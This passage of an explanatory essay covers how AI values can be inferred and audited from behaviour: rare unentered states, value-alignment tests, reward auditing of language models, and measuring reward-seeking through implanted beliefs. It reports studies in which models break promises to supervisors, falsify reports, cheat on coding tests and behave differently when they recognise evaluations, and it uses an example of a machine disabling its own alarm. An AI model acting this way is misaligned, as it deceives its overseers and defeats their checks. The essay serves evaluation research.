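Values may also change after the measurement. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goals can shift gradually when it works for a long time without human oversight, and that the changes in its behaviour may be subtle. Further training can also change an agent's values.

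### States that the machine never entered

Untested conditions include states that the machine could have entered but never did. Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm gives such a state a value of minus infinity. If the log contains no arrivals in state j, lowering V(j) always makes the recorded transitions more probable, so the best-fitting V(j) has no lower limit. A reader might conclude that the machine would avoid this state whatever the alternative, when it may have had no opportunity to enter it.

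Suppose the panel has a red light, which means that the machine has switched off its own alarm, and this light has never come on. The machine can switch off the alarm only while a maintenance hatch is open, and the hatch was open for 1,000 seconds of the month. During those seconds, an uncontrolled machine would have entered the red state with probability 0.25 each time. If the real machine enters it with probability u, the chance of no entries in 1,000 independent opportunities is (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when u is about 0.003, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that u is below 0.003. In an LMDP, log [u(j|i)/p(j|i)] equals V(j) − log G(i), so

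V(red) − log G(i) < log (0.003/0.25) ≈ −4.4.

G(i) is the average desirability of the next state for an uncontrolled machine. The red state is therefore at least 4.4 less desirable than this average, which is good evidence that the agent is averse to it if the baseline is right.

With N opportunities and no entries, the upper limit on u is about 3/N. The limit on the value is then log [3/(Np)], where Np is the number of entries we would expect without control. Here is the same calculation for other baselines, still with 1,000 opportunities:

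| Baseline probability of entering red | Entries expected without control | Upper limit on V(red) − log G(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | −4.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1 | +1.1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | +8.0 |

In the last two rows, the log is compatible with a machine that is attracted to the red state. This is a problem because many of the outcomes we most want to rule out almost never happen by accident. If the baseline probability is one in a million, the engineer needs about three million opportunities without an entry before she has any evidence of aversion.

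Analysts often avoid infinite estimates by adding one imaginary entry and one imaginary non-entry to the data. With 1,000 real opportunities and no real entries, this gives u = 1/1,002 and a value 5.5 below the average. But if the hatch had never been open, the imaginary data alone would give u = 1/2, and the red state would seem to be 0.69 above the average.

The limit also applies only to the context that the engineer sampled. If a technician stood beside the machine whenever the hatch was open, all 1,000 of the engineer's observations are of a machine with a technician next to it. Under an LMDP, the result would extend to other contexts, because each state has a single desirability regardless of which state the machine came from, but the engineer can't check whether that extension is correct without data from those contexts.

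### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to design a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function, and as approximately aligned if its policy comes within ε of the optimum from every starting state.

Their main results assume that the robot is perfectly rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. For every state, the tester compares the best action under the person's reward with each worse action and calculates the difference in discounted feature counts. The robot passes if its own reward weights give every difference a positive score.

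If the person wants the two-state machine to be in state B, the test reduces to r(B) > r(A). Unlike Ng and Russell's condition, r(B) ≥ r(A), this strict inequality excludes zero reward, under which the machine might push or wait. One honest answer to "do you prefer B to A?" is therefore enough to verify alignment, although it doesn't determine the size of the reward. In a grid with a goal, ordinary squares and water, two questions about pairs of routes were enough.

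Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward, even if the actions and their effects are different. The result holds when the tester can construct any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it.

If we don't assume that the agent is rational, no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment. A machine that randomly pushes half the time will pass a test of ten pushes about once in 1,024 attempts. A longer test reduces this statistical uncertainty. The more serious problem is that, without assuming rationality, the tester can no longer extrapolate from a few answers to all other situations. A robot that gives the right answers only because it recognises the questions would also pass.

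In a driving simulator, the best tests were perfectly accurate when a computer program simulated the human, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

### Auditing a language model's reward

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Their method returns a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward, so an auditor can see how uncertain the inferred reward is.

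They first trained models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from the text alone. For each prompt, they took a continuation o⁺ from the trained model and a continuation o⁻ from the original model. They assumed that the reward of a text is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is an average of the language model's own numerical representation of the text, and that the trained model's text is the better one with probability

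1 / (1 + exp(−αθ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])).

They gave each weight in θ a normal prior centred on zero, then updated these distributions in five rounds, each with a new fifth of the data.

In the final and most convincing test, they trained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the reward from round two or later, toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. With the reward from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly, which shows that the test can expose a bad reward estimate. On a second task, on helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's text in about 73 per cent of pairs.

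Bou and colleagues also treat the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is going away. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, the log-determinant of the covariance, which measures the volume of the distribution on a log scale, was −196 with single-round inference and −897 with sequential updates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each new pair in their model can only narrow the curves, whichever text we label as better. The curves would narrow even if we assigned the labels at random. The log-determinant also sums over all the weights, so a large fall can reflect only a small narrowing of each curve. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's representation, a fall of 701 makes the typical curve only about 16 per cent narrower.

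The uncertainty of a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation probably follows from the formula, since uncertainty about θ has a larger effect on θ·φ when φ is far from the average. An auditor can still use high uncertainty as a warning that a text is unlike those used for the estimate.

The audit depends on several of the premises above. It treats a whole response as a single action with no future, so the ambiguity between reward and future value can't arise. Like the implicit reward, it can't detect a bad tendency that a trained model shares with its original version. The researchers also knew the right answer, because they had chosen the classifier. The experiments show that the method can recover a known training reward well enough to train another model, which is a narrower result than the paper's description of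 the method as a way to verify what language models are truly trying to achieve.

### Changing what a model believes

Reinforcement learning uses a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. Suppose one model does what its developers want, and another does whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two behave identically, so we can't tell which is which by reading logs of their behaviour.

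Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, but never show a model acting on this information.

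The opposition between grader and leadership is essential because when researchers changed models' beliefs about only one party at a time in early experiments, the models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might then adopt it to please users.

Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although they needed the tool to finish. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

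| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Under the soft choice rule, changing the belief shifted the difference in value between breaking and keeping the promise by 0.7τ in the early version and 4.2τ in the late one, where τ is the temperature. A lower temperature in the late version would also widen the gap between these two figures. The researchers examined other explanations, including that later versions absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that none accounted for the trend. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar result.

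This design removes the need for a baseline. The two copies start from the same model, so whatever they would do anyway cancels out when we compare them, just as the worms' inertia did in the comparison of fed and starved worms. But this works only if the documents change nothing except the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after this training.

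They tested the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did. Redwood Research had trained another version of gpt-oss-120b in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. In that version, the average effect of the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

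Rare behaviour was hard to measure here too. The researchers chose tasks that gave the models frequent opportunities to show each coding style, and they used the imaginary observations described above to avoid infinite log-odds. But in one set of tasks, a model almost never used one of the styles, so the estimates were very uncertain.

The experiment shows how strongly a model responds to its beliefs about the grader. A value function would also show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The trend comes from a single training run. If the method finds no effect in a new model, the model may not be seeking reward, or it may not have absorbed the documents.

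### Models that recognise tests

Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences into training documents partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested if its prompt states them. Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which was which. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of three leading developers did better than that developer's older ones. Models might notice tests less often if nobody asked.

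Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model can act on such cues, two models with different values can produce exactly the same results in every test and still behave differently elsewhere. Passing the tests then shows only that a model belongs to the group that would pass them. This is another version of the rare-state problem, because if the system can tell tests from real use, "not being tested" is a condition that never occurs in the test data.

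We can't infer from the theorem how often models behave differently in tests, and the evidence is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models often behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

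Newer models may change their behaviour more when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that called the environment a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. Anthropic's own audit of the related Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company's report gives little idea of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

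Some evaluators already decline to draw conclusions from good results. Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is quoted by the news site Transformer as saying that the model recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish the model's reliability in other settings.

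Access to internal states gives the engineer an advantage over someone who sees only behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models, and in all six the probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. She could add "looks like a test" to her description of each state and check whether the machine's transitions depend on it. Researchers can also change this internal signal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. However, they knew which behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it.

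### Ruling out bad values

Even if we cannot verify that a system's values are good, we may be able to rule out some bad ones, which can require much less information. From state 2, the three-state machine moves to state 3 four times as often as to state 1. It therefore prefers state 1 to state 3 only if an *uncontrolled* machine would move to state 3 more than four times as often as to state 1. The engineer's baseline makes the two moves equally likely, and her colleague's makes the move to state 3 sixteen times as likely. To rule out a preference for state 1, the owner doesn't need the exact baseline, only good evidence that this ratio is below four, provided that the LMDP is a good model of the machine.

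Tests that a model might recognise can still reveal bad values, because failing is often more informative than passing. Suppose 10 per cent of models have bad values, these models recognise a test well enough to pass it 95 per cent of the time, and good models pass 99 per cent of the time. A pass lowers the probability that a model has bad values only from 10 to 9.6 per cent, while a failure raises it to 36 per cent. Santos-Grueiro likewise says that tests can find violations and put limits on bad behaviour in the conditions they cover, but cannot identify a model's values.

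This is a good reason to derive value functions and run such tests, but people may read too much into a favourable result. A table that gives state 3 a value of 1.39 looks like a measurement, and someone deciding whether to deploy the system may never learn what baseline was assumed or which states the system had no chance to enter. A favourable table could lead the owner to remove supervision that they might have tightened if they had been told "we don't know".

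The danger grows if developers use the results to decide when to stop training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, warns that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded, not its preferences. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have bad values, and an audit catches 8 of them. If the developers discard those 8, only 2 of the remaining 92 models are bad. If they instead retrain the 8 until they pass, and the training merely hides the problem in 4 of them, 6 of the 100 approved models are bad. An audit is therefore more informative if developers do not train against it. Its report should also state the assumed baseline and how many opportunities the system had to enter each state.
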